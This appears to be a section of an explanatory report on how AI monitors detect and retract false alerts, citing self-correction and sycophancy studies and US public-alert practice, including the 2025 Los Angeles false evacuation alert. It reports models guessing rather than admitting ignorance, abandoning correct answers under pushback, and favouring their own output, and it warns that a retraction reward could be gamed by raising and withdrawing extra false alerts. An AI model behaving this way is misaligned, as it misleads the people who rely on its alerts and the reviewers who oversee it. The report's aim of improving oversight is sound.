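These models failed mainly at detecting the error, so an instruction to be honest about mistakes would probably not have helped much. The separate questions worked better because they made the model look up one fact at a time. An operator could do the same with an alert. If a monitor has flagged an essay as a threat, the operator could start a fresh conversation and ask who wrote the essay, for which class, and whether the violent passage is a quotation.

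### The same error in someone else's text

Models correct errors more readily when the errors seem to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The question and the error were identical, and only the label for the speaker changed. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

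The 14 open models Tsui tested had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model would have a blind spot of 65% if it reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

These figures come from errors that Tsui inserted, including simple ones such as an answer that was off by one. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and showed each model its errors as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, probably in part because they lacked the knowledge to recognize some of them. These lower rates are the better guide for AI monitors, because a monitor's false alerts are its own errors.

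Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common collections of training conversations, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after a model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training.

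Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so they may well notice more of their own errors than the models in these two studies. The 64.5% average covers only models that do not reason this way, and Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models because those models already retract often.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Current models have been tested more thoroughly on a related ability, admitting that they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them factual questions on many topics and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses at among those it can't answer correctly:

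hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported this rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

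Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 questions, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If the second answers only 4% of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives 16 wrong answers, which is under 3% of its answers. Models that know more facts can still guess when they don't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test, but it still guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer.

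Developers can evidently lower the rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

If a monitor guesses when a log entry is ambiguous, its alert will look as firm as one about a clear entry, and reviewers won't be able to tell which alerts to check first. An operator choosing a model for this work should consider its hallucination rate as well as its accuracy. But a monitor that sends no alert when it is unsure could miss real dangers, so it should send those cases to a reviewer.

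### Pressure to withdraw a correct alert

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up its answer whenever a user objects. This would be dangerous in a monitor, because a student, or an intruder who had gained access to its conversation, could talk it out of a justified alert. But a model that never changes its answer can't correct a false alert, so a useful test has to measure how often a model keeps justified alerts and how often it retracts false ones.

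Lee (2026) did this with four small open models in *Room to Reconsider*. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee counted how often each model corrected a wrong answer and how often it abandoned a right one. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-4B, on a broad set of exam questions. A token is a word or part of a word.

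| Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12% | 8% | −1.3 points (within the margin of error) |
| 1,024 tokens | 43% | 14% | +5.7 points |

When the model could reason through the question again, it corrected far more errors and abandoned only somewhat more right answers. If this applies to monitors, a monitor that must answer a challenge with a single code will rarely correct itself.

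Lee also derives a break-even rule. If c is the share of wrong answers fixed and k the share of right answers abandoned, a challenge improves accuracy when:

share of answers that were right at first < c ÷ (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the unrounded rates give a break-even point of 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. The rule treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but for alerts they rarely are. In the earlier evacuation example, withdrawing a false alert right after people reached safety saved 10 units, while withdrawing a true one lost 990. Because the loss is 99 times the saving, the break-even point becomes c ÷ (c + 99k), or about 3%. Asking "Are you sure?" about every alert would then do more good than harm only if fewer than about 3% of the alerts were true.

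*Not One Belief* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeating the question led them to fix wrong ones. The study used conversational question answering, where many answers are short facts. A model can't rework a misremembered fact the way it can rework an exam question. Alerts are probably more like exam questions, because the monitor can reread the log or essay.

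A model can also concede politely without retracting its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right", but with long replies it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. A person who read only the opening could easily think the model had withdrawn its answer. A monitor should therefore record the alert's status in a separate field for people and programs to rely on.

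### How newer models respond to pushback

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Because a model asked twice may change its answer without any pressure, they replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback and took the difference as the effect of that line.

On moral questions, which models gave way depended on how the user pushed back. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pushback. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. The corresponding increases for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of pushback had an effect on Claude Opus 5. An operator choosing a model for a monitor could easily pick the wrong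 one by testing with only one kind of objection.

The moral questions had no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by recalculating. Under four of the six polite lines, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of those replies ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

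Older small models vary just as much. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content flipped 39% of the usable answers from Llama 3.1-8B, 11% from Mistral 7B and under 1% from Gemma 2 9B, though Gemma's figure comes from a test that produced very few flips.

Making a model less likely to abandon right answers can also stop it from correcting wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity until it stopped abandoning right answers, which it had done 6% of the time. The share of wrong answers it fixed fell from 14% to under 2%, so accuracy did not improve. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, and abandoning right answers and fixing wrong ones were easier to separate with long replies. Lee also tried instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect, but tested this only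 with short replies.

### Review by a separate model or in a fresh conversation

Models overlook errors in their own replies, so an obvious remedy is to have the same model in a fresh conversation, or a different model, review the alert.

Researchers have measured the benefit of a fresh view only indirectly. Tsui's experiment changed the apparent author of an error but kept the same model. This greatly helped the models catch inserted errors, but they still caught at most 10.8% of natural ones. At that rate, a monitor that reread 10,000 of its false alerts as if someone else had written them would catch about 1,080. Yang and Jia's separate questions can't provide a better estimate, because their study included only errors that those questions had exposed.

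Using a different model to review live alerts is a reasonable proposal, but these experiments did not test it. The closest existing example is at the gravitational-wave observatories, where a neural network checks candidates that other software has found and people make the final decision. A second language model may share many of the first one's errors.

A monitor may also be biased towards its own alerts, which is another reason not to let it review them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If a monitor does the same with alerts, it will tend to keep an alert that a human reviewer has correctly dismissed. The tasks were things like research and writing, so the size of this effect for alerts is unknown. Human reviewers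 can also err by trusting a monitor's score too much.

Showing a model the reasoning behind a wrong answer can also make it less likely to retract that answer. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer with a full calculation that contained one error. Under the two lines they used to dispute the answer, the model gave it up 29 and 41 percentage points less often than when it saw only the wrong value and verdict. A correct calculation also made the model less likely to give up a correct answer, but that result was unclear when they repeated the test on new problems.

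A monitor's explanation could keep a reviewing model from recognising a false alert in the same way. The reviewing model should probably look at the original data and record its own judgment before it reads the explanation. That order hasn't been tested on alerts, but testing it would take little effort.

### New evidence instead of another reading

A monitor can catch a mistake in its reasoning by rereading the same data, but rereading can't show that a sensor was broken or that a teacher had assigned the essay. The monitor needs outside information for that, such as a second camera angle or the text of the assignment.

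Under Bayes' theorem, a monitor should not change its estimate of the danger in response to a question like "Are you sure?" if the user is as likely to ask it after a true alert as after a false one. It should lower its estimate sharply if a guard looks at the object and reports a bag of chips.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses this distinction in its measurements. It defines "unsupported yielding" as dropping a correct answer when the user offers no new information, and "rational updating" as fixing a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As its title suggests, training against unsupported yielding can weaken rational updating. Tests of a monitor should therefore include both true alerts challenged without evidence and false alerts challenged with good evidence.

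A monitor also has to judge whether the evidence is genuine, which these tests largely leave out. An intruder could write a convincing note claiming that the suspicious logins were a scheduled exercise. The monitor should be able to check that claim against a source the intruder can't edit, such as the security team's calendar, before it lowers the probability of an intrusion.

### Attaching a probability to each alert

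A monitor could attach a probability to each alert and update it as evidence arrived, and other software could withdraw the alert if the probability fell below the retraction threshold. The monitor would then not need to say unprompted that it had been wrong, which Yang and Jia's models usually failed to do. This would work only if the monitor updated the probability correctly.

The evidence for this is indirect. Lee measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, which may differ from the confidence it would state if asked. In about 80% of pairs made up of one right answer that Qwen3-4B later abandoned and one that it kept, the model was less confident in the abandoned answer. But it still abandoned 11% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep a true alert when someone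 objects.

Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times. Huang and Zhang collected 21 answers to each moral question and looked at how evenly they split. The effect of pushback was nearly 40 percentage points larger on closely split questions than on questions where every answer agreed. An operator could run a monitor several times on the same data and send split results to a person. This would take more computing, and it would miss an error that the model makes every time.

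Written probabilities are practical because anyone can read them and check them against later outcomes. But none of these results shows that asking a model to write one leads to better retractions, and an operator has to confirm that the numbers are calibrated before letting software act on them.

### Training a model to retract

Training has also produced large improvements. Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections. This reduced the blind spot by 76%, somewhat less than adding the word "Wait" did. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1-8B to follow wrong answers with "is not the correct answer" and right ones with "is the correct answer". The share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 85%.

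The trained model also retracted more right answers. Yang and Jia report that precision, the share of retractions that were justified, fell from 90% to 78%. How many right answers the model withdrew is more useful for alerts, and can be calculated from their figures because half of the test answers were wrong. The last column uses the costs from the evacuation example to show how low the share of true alerts must be for the retractions to do more good than harm.

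| Llama 3.1-8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Helps if true alerts are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 26% | 3% | 8.4% |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% | 4.6% |
| Pushed toward doubt only where a separate probe judged the answer wrong | 74% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Trained to retract | 85% | 24% | 3.5% |
| "Is" added, and pushed toward doubt on every answer | 97% | 96% | 1.0% |

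The model in the last row withdraws nearly every alert, so its retractions carry almost no information. Its break-even point is 1%, which is also the point at which the cost rule would retract an alert without any new evidence.

The best choice among the other rows depends on the base rate. If 1% of alerts are true, the trained model is best, because it retracts most of the false alerts and there are few true ones to lose. If 5% are true, the harm from its mistaken retractions outweighs that benefit, and the unchanged model is better. The two models do equally well when about 2.8% of alerts are true.

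Real monitors would probably do worse than the table suggests. The model had the knowledge to reject every wrong answer in the table, and the trained model was tested on the same kind of question it was trained on. A false alert caused by a fault in the data could be much harder to recognize.

Both experiments trained models on written examples. A further step would be to reward a model during training for retracting false alerts. If the reward counted only justified retractions, the model could increase it by withdrawing every alert, or by raising extra false alerts and then withdrawing them. A safer reward would be based on the whole case, from first alert to final status, with a penalty for every false alert and a much larger one for withdrawing a true alert.

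## How a retraction reaches everyone who got the alert

A monitor that detects its own false alert still has to send a correction to everyone who received the alert. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County canceled a misdirected evacuation warning in less than three minutes, but nearly 10 million residents waited about 20 minutes for a correction. Old warnings then kept appearing on phones through the night.

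The rules for delivering corrections come from public warning, so applying them to AI monitors is an inference.

### From the sender to the phone

In the United States, a state or local agency usually writes an alert in a private vendor's software and sends it to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. IPAWS authenticates the message and passes it to phones, radio and television, weather radio and internet services. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that each of these routes once required a separate process. A FEMA flow chart also shows alerts going to sirens, billboards and car screens.

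Most carriers send alerts to phones by cell broadcast, in which a tower transmits to every phone in range at once. This is fast, but the sender gets no list of the phones that showed the alert. Carriers also differ in how often they repeat an alert. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) cites letters from 2021 in which AT&T reported repeating alerts every 60 seconds and Verizon reported repeating them only once, after a minute. T-Mobile had repeated a test message six times on its newer networks, at five-minute intervals.

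Newer phones compare their own location with the alert's target area and hide alerts meant for somewhere else. If the owner has turned location services off, the phone shows every alert it receives. The FCC tested this feature with 37 emergency management agencies in 2022. More than two thirds of the phones capable of hiding an alert failed to do so correctly, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026). An agency therefore can't tell from the area it selected who saw a false alert.

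### A message and its cancellation

IPAWS accepts alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol. The standard requires every message to include an identifier, a sender, the time sent, a status, a type and a scope, which is "Public" for general warnings. OASIS defines five types. "Alert" gives the first notice of an event, "Update" replaces an earlier message, and "Cancel" withdraws one. "Ack" confirms that a recipient has received and accepted a message, and "Error" rejects it.

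A sender corrects or retracts an alert by sending a new message whose "references" field identifies the old one, not by editing the original. In the invented example below, an AI monitoring hillside cameras has mistaken fog for smoke.

| Field | Alert | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | fire-0417 | fire-0418 |
| Sender | pine-county-alerts | pine-county-alerts |
| Sent | 2026-12-01T14:00:00-08:00 | 2026-12-01T14:06:00-08:00 |
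| Status | Actual | Actual |
| Type | Alert | Cancel |
| Scope | Public | Public |
| References | None | pine-county-alerts,fire-0417,2026-12-01T14:00:00-08:00 |
| Area | Pine Canyon, with map coordinates | Everywhere the alert arrived |
| Expires | 2026-12-01T15:00:00-08:00 | 2026-12-01T18:00:00-08:00 |
| Instruction | Leave Pine Canyon now. | Disregard the 2:00 p.m. alert. There is no fire. |

The cancellation has its own identifier, so a program won't discard it as a duplicate of the alert. A program that receives it looks up fire-0417 and marks that alert as canceled. The cancellation also expires three hours later than the alert, so a device that reconnects at 4 p.m. can still get it.

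The standard makes the references field optional, even for a cancellation. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that publish alerts, requires at least one reference in every "Update" or "Cancel". An AI monitor should follow Google's rule, because a cancellation that doesn't name an alert leaves each recipient to guess which one it withdraws.

Programs also can't rely on the "Cancel" type alone to detect retractions. Google's guide reproduces a US tsunami cancellation from January 2013 that has the type "Update" and refers to three earlier messages. A program that checked only for "Cancel" would have missed it. Notes from OASIS suggest barring explanations from "Cancel" messages, although senders commonly include them. Under that rule, the instruction in the example would need a separate message.

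Google recommends letting an alert expire where possible, sending an "Update" marked as an all-clear if not, and using "Cancel" only as a last resort. This order suits a storm that has passed, but not a false alert, which people may still believe after it expires.

### What a cancel command does

In one of the standard's scenarios, officials cancel a false alarm, and automatic phone dialers stop calling, broadcasters air the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal. Real US systems do much less, as Ham (2019), a systems architect for IPAWS, described in *CAP Cancel question*.

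| Route | Effect of "Cancel" |
|---|---|
| Phones | Carriers take the alert out of service immediately |
| Radio and television | Almost none, because stations rarely repeat an alert |
| Public internet feed | Undefined, so each program interprets the cancellation for itself |

People don't learn from any of these effects that the alert was wrong. FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) warns agencies that the public won't hear about a cancellation and that any correction needs a new alert. Agencies don't need permission from FEMA or the FCC to send one. IPAWS also rejects requests to cancel an alert that has already expired, as Ham noted, so agencies can correct it only by sending a new message.

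On phones, an "Update" removes the old alert and displays a new one, so it is a better choice than canceling when the text of the correction is ready. If staff still have to write it, they should cancel first to stop the alert from spreading. FEMA warns that some vendors' software may not offer either function, so an agency should check its own software before it needs to correct an alert.

A new message still won't reach everyone. FEMA notes that a phone can receive an alert and miss the update because its owner has turned alerts off or left the area. A false alert can cause both, since people who are angry about it may turn alerts off, and people who obey an evacuation order drive away from the towers that will broadcast the correction. The correction should therefore cover the places evacuees are likely to go, as well as the area that got the alert. Radio and television may not reach the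 people whose phones miss it, because stations don't have to carry state and local alerts and FEMA expects they probably won't forward corrections.

### Los Angeles, 9 January 2025

The Palisades and Eaton fires had been burning for two days when the smaller Kenneth Fire broke out near West Hills, in the San Fernando Valley. Los Angeles County sent its alerts with Genasys software. *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025) reported that the software had already given staff trouble on 7 January, when they selected several evacuation zones and it alerted only one, so they had to send a separate alert for each zone. Genasys told the county the next day that it had found an underlying issue, but it is unclear whether that issue contributed to the failure on 9 January.

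At 3:56 p.m. that day, staff sent an evacuation warning meant for the area near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to the whole county, which has about 10 million residents, and to some people in neighboring counties. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports a congressional inquiry's finding that staff had selected the right area, but its outline never reached the part of IPAWS that serves phones. It adds that the software did not warn staff that the outline was missing.

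The alert's format helps explain why losing the outline had such a large effect. According to a guide from OnSolve, another vendor, every wireless alert must include a county code, but an outline is optional. Genasys says its software adds the code of any county the outline touches so that older phones also get the alert. Without the outline, the message was still valid, but the only area it specified was probably all of Los Angeles County. Phones also could not hide the alert, because they had no coordinates to compare with their own location.

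Genasys disputes that this was a software failure and blames a network disruption that removed the target area from one channel. The company told CBS News that it could not reproduce the error (*Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, 2025). A network fault may well have removed the target area, but the software then let an alert for one neighborhood go to an entire county without warning staff. Genasys has since added a check that tells staff when an alert has no specific target area and will go countywide. It would be safer to block such an alert until someone confirms that the whole county is in danger.

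Recipients had little chance of spotting the mistake themselves. The alert said that an evacuation warning "has been issued in your area", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After faulty cell alerts during fire emergency, L.A. County overhauls its system* (2025). LAist's *LA County has some answers* reported that the alert went to Long Beach and even Catalina Island, and that its link to further details probably failed for anyone who tried it.

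Staff canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. A carrier that repeated alerts every minute would have broadcast it three times by then. The corrected message followed about 20 minutes later, and LAist described it as just as loud as the first. The correction came faster than those in Hawaii and Ontario, but more than 85% of the delay again came after staff knew about the error. A prepared correction could have removed most of that delay.

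The Los Angeles error also shows why a sender has to record where an alert went. The county's software still had the small area that staff had selected, so a correction sent to that area would have reached only the people the warning was meant for. Los Angeles County (2025) wrote in its letter to Garcia that the error became obvious only once the alert was public. A monitor should confirm delivery with test phones or carrier reports, because its own screen shows only what it tried to send.

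### Alerts that arrived with none in force

Phones kept receiving evacuation warnings that evening and the next day. The county called them "echoes". One widespread alert woke people at 4:24 a.m., and LAist reported that the county took nearly three hours to acknowledge the mistake. It directed residents to an online map that was not loading at 7:30.

County staff checked their own software and an independent tracking service run by PBS, the public broadcaster, but could not find the source. In text messages that Kofsky quotes, one coordinator told a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." Some of the echoes were other agencies' alerts, which suggested that the fault was outside the county's system. The emergency office eventually wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help, saying that it had no active alerts and could not stop the messages.

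The first explanation for the duplicate and delayed alerts was that fires had knocked out cell towers, which then sent stored alerts when they came back online. Los Angeles County (2025) pointed to damaged towers on 10 January, and its April letter still gave the loss of power as the most likely cause. The congressional inquiry rejected this explanation in May and attributed the alerts to network overload, a lack of unique message identifiers and long alert durations.

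A phone can sound the same alert twice when carriers give that alert different identifiers. For example, a phone shows an alert that its own carrier has numbered 17, then switches to another carrier's network, which has numbered the same alert 52. The phone has no record of alert 52, so it sounds the alarm again. The FCC found that one carrier used different numbers on different generations of its own network, so customers could get a duplicate when their phone moved between them. The agency considers this a possible source of some of the duplicates in Los Angeles.

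The other causes could easily have made this worse. An overloaded network may push phones to switch connections more often, and a long alert gives them more chances to pick up a second copy. At one broadcast a minute, an hour-long alert goes out about 60 times and a day-long alert about 1,440 times. The FCC also knows of duplicates near the end of 24-hour alerts, when phones delete their record of the alert too early and treat the next broadcast as new.

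Missing identifiers don't fully explain the echoes of canceled alerts, because a phone can show a second copy only if something is still transmitting or delivering it. The county ran both of its checks on IPAWS, so it could not rule out that a carrier's network was still handling an old message. Network overload might explain that, but the inquiry's published findings don't include the path of any single echo.

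KNX News reported in *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* that the county's own 130-page review did not mention the false alert, because it covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The review therefore left out the minutes between the cancellation and the correction, which other agencies could have learned the most from.

In June 2026, the FCC proposed that every wireless alert carry a single identifier shared across carriers, possibly a shortened version of the one IPAWS already assigns. It also asked whether carriers should repeat each alert at least once a minute while it is in force, and stop five minutes before the end of a 24-hour alert. Neither is a final rule. More frequent broadcasts would help corrections reach phones that were briefly out of range, but would also spread a false alert further before anyone canceled it. The shared identifier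 should come first, because without it more broadcasts would probably produce more duplicate alerts.

Los Angeles County has already made a simpler change by adding the date and time to its message templates. Someone who gets an echo at 4 a.m. can then see that it is 12 hours old, though the change doesn't prevent echoes.

### Delivery requirements for AI monitors

These practices and failures suggest six requirements for an AI monitor. FEMA and the FCC have already established some of them for public alerts, while others are only proposals.

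| Requirement | Closest practice in US public alerts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Send the retraction by every route the alert took | FEMA tells agencies to put this in their procedures | Established |
| Give alerts short lives | Alerts can have an expiry time, but may last up to a day | Expiry is established; short lives are a proposal |
| Authenticate retractions | IPAWS requires a digital signature on every message | Established in IPAWS, but not on every route |
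| Keep a record of every recipient | None for cell broadcast | Proposal |
| Require acknowledgment from those who can use force | The standard has an "Ack" type | Proposal |
| Make machines recheck an alert before acting | None for an alert's current status | Proposal |

Most AI monitors should be able to keep a record of recipients more easily than a phone carrier can, because they usually send alerts to known accounts. The record should include the route, the delivery time and whether the recipient opened the message. If recipients forward an alert, the monitor may have no record of the people they send it to, so each system that passes an alert on should keep its own list and send the retraction to everyone on it. This works only if people forward a link to the alert instead of a screenshot.

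Each route that carried the alert needs a backup for the retraction. If a school's messaging system fails after delivering a gun alert, the monitor's operator needs the recipients' phone numbers. FEMA's guide also recommends telling the police about a false alert, because the public may call them first.

People who can use force should have to acknowledge a retraction, because recipients can overlook one, as the principal at Kenwood High School did. If each of 15 recipients has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all 15 notice it is 46% (0.95¹⁵). If the system tries again with those who haven't responded, with the same chance of success, that figure rises to 96%. The second attempt should use another route, such as a phone call, since someone who missed a text message because they had put their phone away may also miss a second text.

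A person has to acknowledge the retraction, because an automatic reply shows only that a device received it. An officer may already be on the way without having seen it. If an officer or dispatcher hasn't responded within about a minute, the alert's owner should call the supervisor on duty. Requiring acknowledgment from everyone who got a public alert would be impractical, and cell broadcast can't collect replies.

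Making alerts expire quickly limits the damage when a retraction fails to arrive. A monitor could set each alert to expire after five minutes and renew it every four while the evidence still supports it. If the monitor crashes, its alerts soon expire and stop setting off new actions. But systems must not treat an expired alert as an all-clear, since the danger may be real and may have caused the monitor to fail. Doors locked in response to the alert should stay locked, and the system should ask a person to check. This method suits machines and control rooms better than the public, because people would soon turn off alerts if their phones sounded an alarm at every renewal.

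Machines should look up an alert's identifier to confirm that the alert is still in force before they act on it. When seconds matter, they can act first. A train should brake before checking an earthquake alert, because braking is fairly easy to reverse and the lookup may fail during a real earthquake. The operator could then use further checks to learn when the train can restart, as the Shinkansen did after Japan withdrew its false warning. A program that dispatches armed officers should always check first and, if the lookup fails, hold the request while a person calls the alert's owner.

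Authentication matters because a forged retraction can send people back into danger. With a digital signature, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and encrypts it with a secret key. The recipient's software decrypts that fingerprint with the matching public key and compares it with one computed from the message that arrived. If anyone has changed the message, the two won't match.

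US broadcasters must reject Common Alerting Protocol messages with an invalid signature, but they may still air messages with no signature. The FCC has proposed closing this gap. The risk of blocking valid alerts seems small, since only 23 of the 20,682 participants in a 2023 national test reported signature problems. Older broadcast equipment, which sends alert data as audio tones, is harder to protect. An FCC advisory panel estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to each message, and that delay could recur each time one station relays an alert to another.

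Recipients of an AI monitor's alerts should verify retractions more strictly than alerts, because leaving shelter during an attack is worse than staying there a little too long. A recipient who can't verify a retraction should keep the alert in force and call the alert's owner.

A signature proves who sent a retraction, but not that the sender was right or that the message is new. An attacker could record a genuine retraction and resend it during a later emergency. Signing the references field prevents the old retraction from cancelling the new alert, because that field identifies an alert that has already ended.

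## What a correction should say and whether people believe it

People can receive a correction and still be unsure whether they are in danger. In May 2020, people in Ridgecrest, California, received a false ShakeAlert warning and then a second message saying that the alert was canceled and required investigation. Nolan (2023) reported in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* that many sheltered for a long time and were still confused after the second message arrived.

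For *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages* (2023), Sutton, Wood and colleagues interviewed 40 people in Ridgecrest and then held focus groups elsewhere in Southern California. Participants didn't understand what the agency was investigating, and they largely disliked a line that praised anyone who had taken cover. Above all, they wanted an explicit statement about their safety.

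One participant pointed out that nobody could give a true all-clear, because a huge earthquake could strike at any moment. Others wanted a definite phrase such as "no further action is required". A sender can satisfy both by telling people that no earthquake set off the alert and that they can stop sheltering, without promising anything about the next hour.

### Wording that people can act on

Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025), in *Are We Safe Yet?*, compared follow-up messages in an online experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon. Participants read an emergency message about an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. One group then read a follow-up about the status of the alert, for example that it had expired. A second group read a follow-up about the danger itself and what they could now do, and a third got no follow-up.

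Participants who got a follow-up reported less fear and anger than those who got none, and thought the agency was more credible and open. On many measures, messages about the danger and the next step did significantly better than those about the alert's status. In *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Sutton (2025) gives an example in which telling people that a threat is contained, the area is safe and they may return is stronger than announcing that a bomb threat message is canceled and shelter orders are lifted.

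A plain description of what has changed works better than the phrase "all clear", according to *The Post-Alert Lexicon* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2025), which provides templates for 45 hazards. The basic template includes the sender's name, a statement that the hazard "is no longer threatening", and what people may resume or stop doing.

That wording suits an all-clear but not a retraction. The Portland experiment also tested all-clear messages, which tell people that a danger has passed, so applying its results to retractions is an inference. The Ridgecrest interviews, which concerned a false alert, support that inference. A retraction needs the same safety statement and instruction, plus a clear admission that the alert was wrong.

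A correction also needs a source and a time, which senders often leave out. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) checked whether US phone alerts gave the source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do. Only 8.5% gave all five. According to a FEMA presentation of data up to April 2022, 34.5% named the organization that sent them. The longer format, which allows 360 characters instead of 90, raised this share only to 52.1%, so lack of space is not the whole reason.

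Complete messages help, but not in every way. Sutton describes an experiment in which 973 New Yorkers read one of three kinds of message about one of five hazards. Messages built from standard, researched wording improved people's understanding, belief and confidence that they could protect themselves, but did not affect whether they felt personally at risk or could decide what to do. The standard wording also did better in a second experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities.

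A missing source or time probably does more harm in a retraction than in an alert. Someone with two contradictory messages on their phone has to work out which is newer and whether the same agency sent both. This is even harder if an old alert reappears after its retraction, as happened in Los Angeles.

The notice USGS posted after the false Nevada alert in December 2025 did better than the Ridgecrest message in one respect, because it stated plainly that the earthquake "did not occur" (The Washington Times, 2025). The rest was about deleting the event and looking for the cause, with nothing about what people should do. USGS promised more information when it learned more but gave no date, and its explanation came 40 days later.

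USGS could draw on a decision tree for when to send such messages, and on templates for several scenarios and channels, which McBride, Bostrom and colleagues (2020) had designed in *Developing post-alert messaging for ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system*. Templates save time, but a badly worded one will confuse people every time an agency uses it. Agencies should test them on members of the public first, as the researchers did with alternative wordings after Ridgecrest.

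### A sample retraction

Suppose that a fire crew has searched Pine Canyon after the invented alert in which an AI monitor mistook fog for smoke. The county could send this retraction, which fits into 360 characters:

> Pine County Fire Department, 2:06 PM: The 2:00 PM alert to leave Pine Canyon was WRONG. There is no fire there. It is safe to stay or return home. An AI camera system mistook fog for smoke, and a crew at the site found no fire. New fires are still possible, so if you get another alert, follow it. Tell anyone you warned. We will send the next update by 3:00 PM.

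| Part | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The sender and the time | People can see who is correcting the alert and which message is newer |
| "The 2:00 PM alert to leave Pine Canyon was WRONG" | It identifies the alert and admits the error |
| "There is no fire there. It is safe to stay or return home" | It answers the question people care about most, then tells them what they can do |
| The fog and the fire crew | They explain the alert and give evidence from outside the monitor |
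| "If you get another alert, follow it" | It limits the retraction to one alert |
| "Tell anyone you warned" | It helps the correction reach people who heard about the alert from someone else |
| "Next update by 3:00 PM" | People know when to look for more |

The alert's identifier, fire-0417, belongs in the data fields for machines, since no resident would recognize it. Sutton advises using capital letters sparingly, so only one word is in capitals. The correction includes a request to tell others because Fallou et al. (2022) found that many users of a voluntary earthquake warning service first reacted to a warning by warning their relatives. Those relatives may never get an official correction.

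Uncertainty is the hardest part to write. Under the cost rule, an operator might retract an evacuation alert when the probability of a real danger falls below 1%. That can be the right decision, but "There is no fire" would overstate the evidence. The county should use those words only if someone has looked. Otherwise it could write "We have found no sign of a fire and no longer advise you to leave", and add what it has checked.

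For most people, a correction that names the evidence is probably more useful than one that gives a percentage. The percentage is more exact, but they have no threshold to compare it with. A resident who reads that a crew has searched only the north side of the canyon can see that the south side is still in doubt. In that case, the county should withdraw the alert only for the north side and tell everyone else to keep leaving. Staff and dispatchers, who do have thresholds, should get the probability as well.

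### How people in Hawaii reacted

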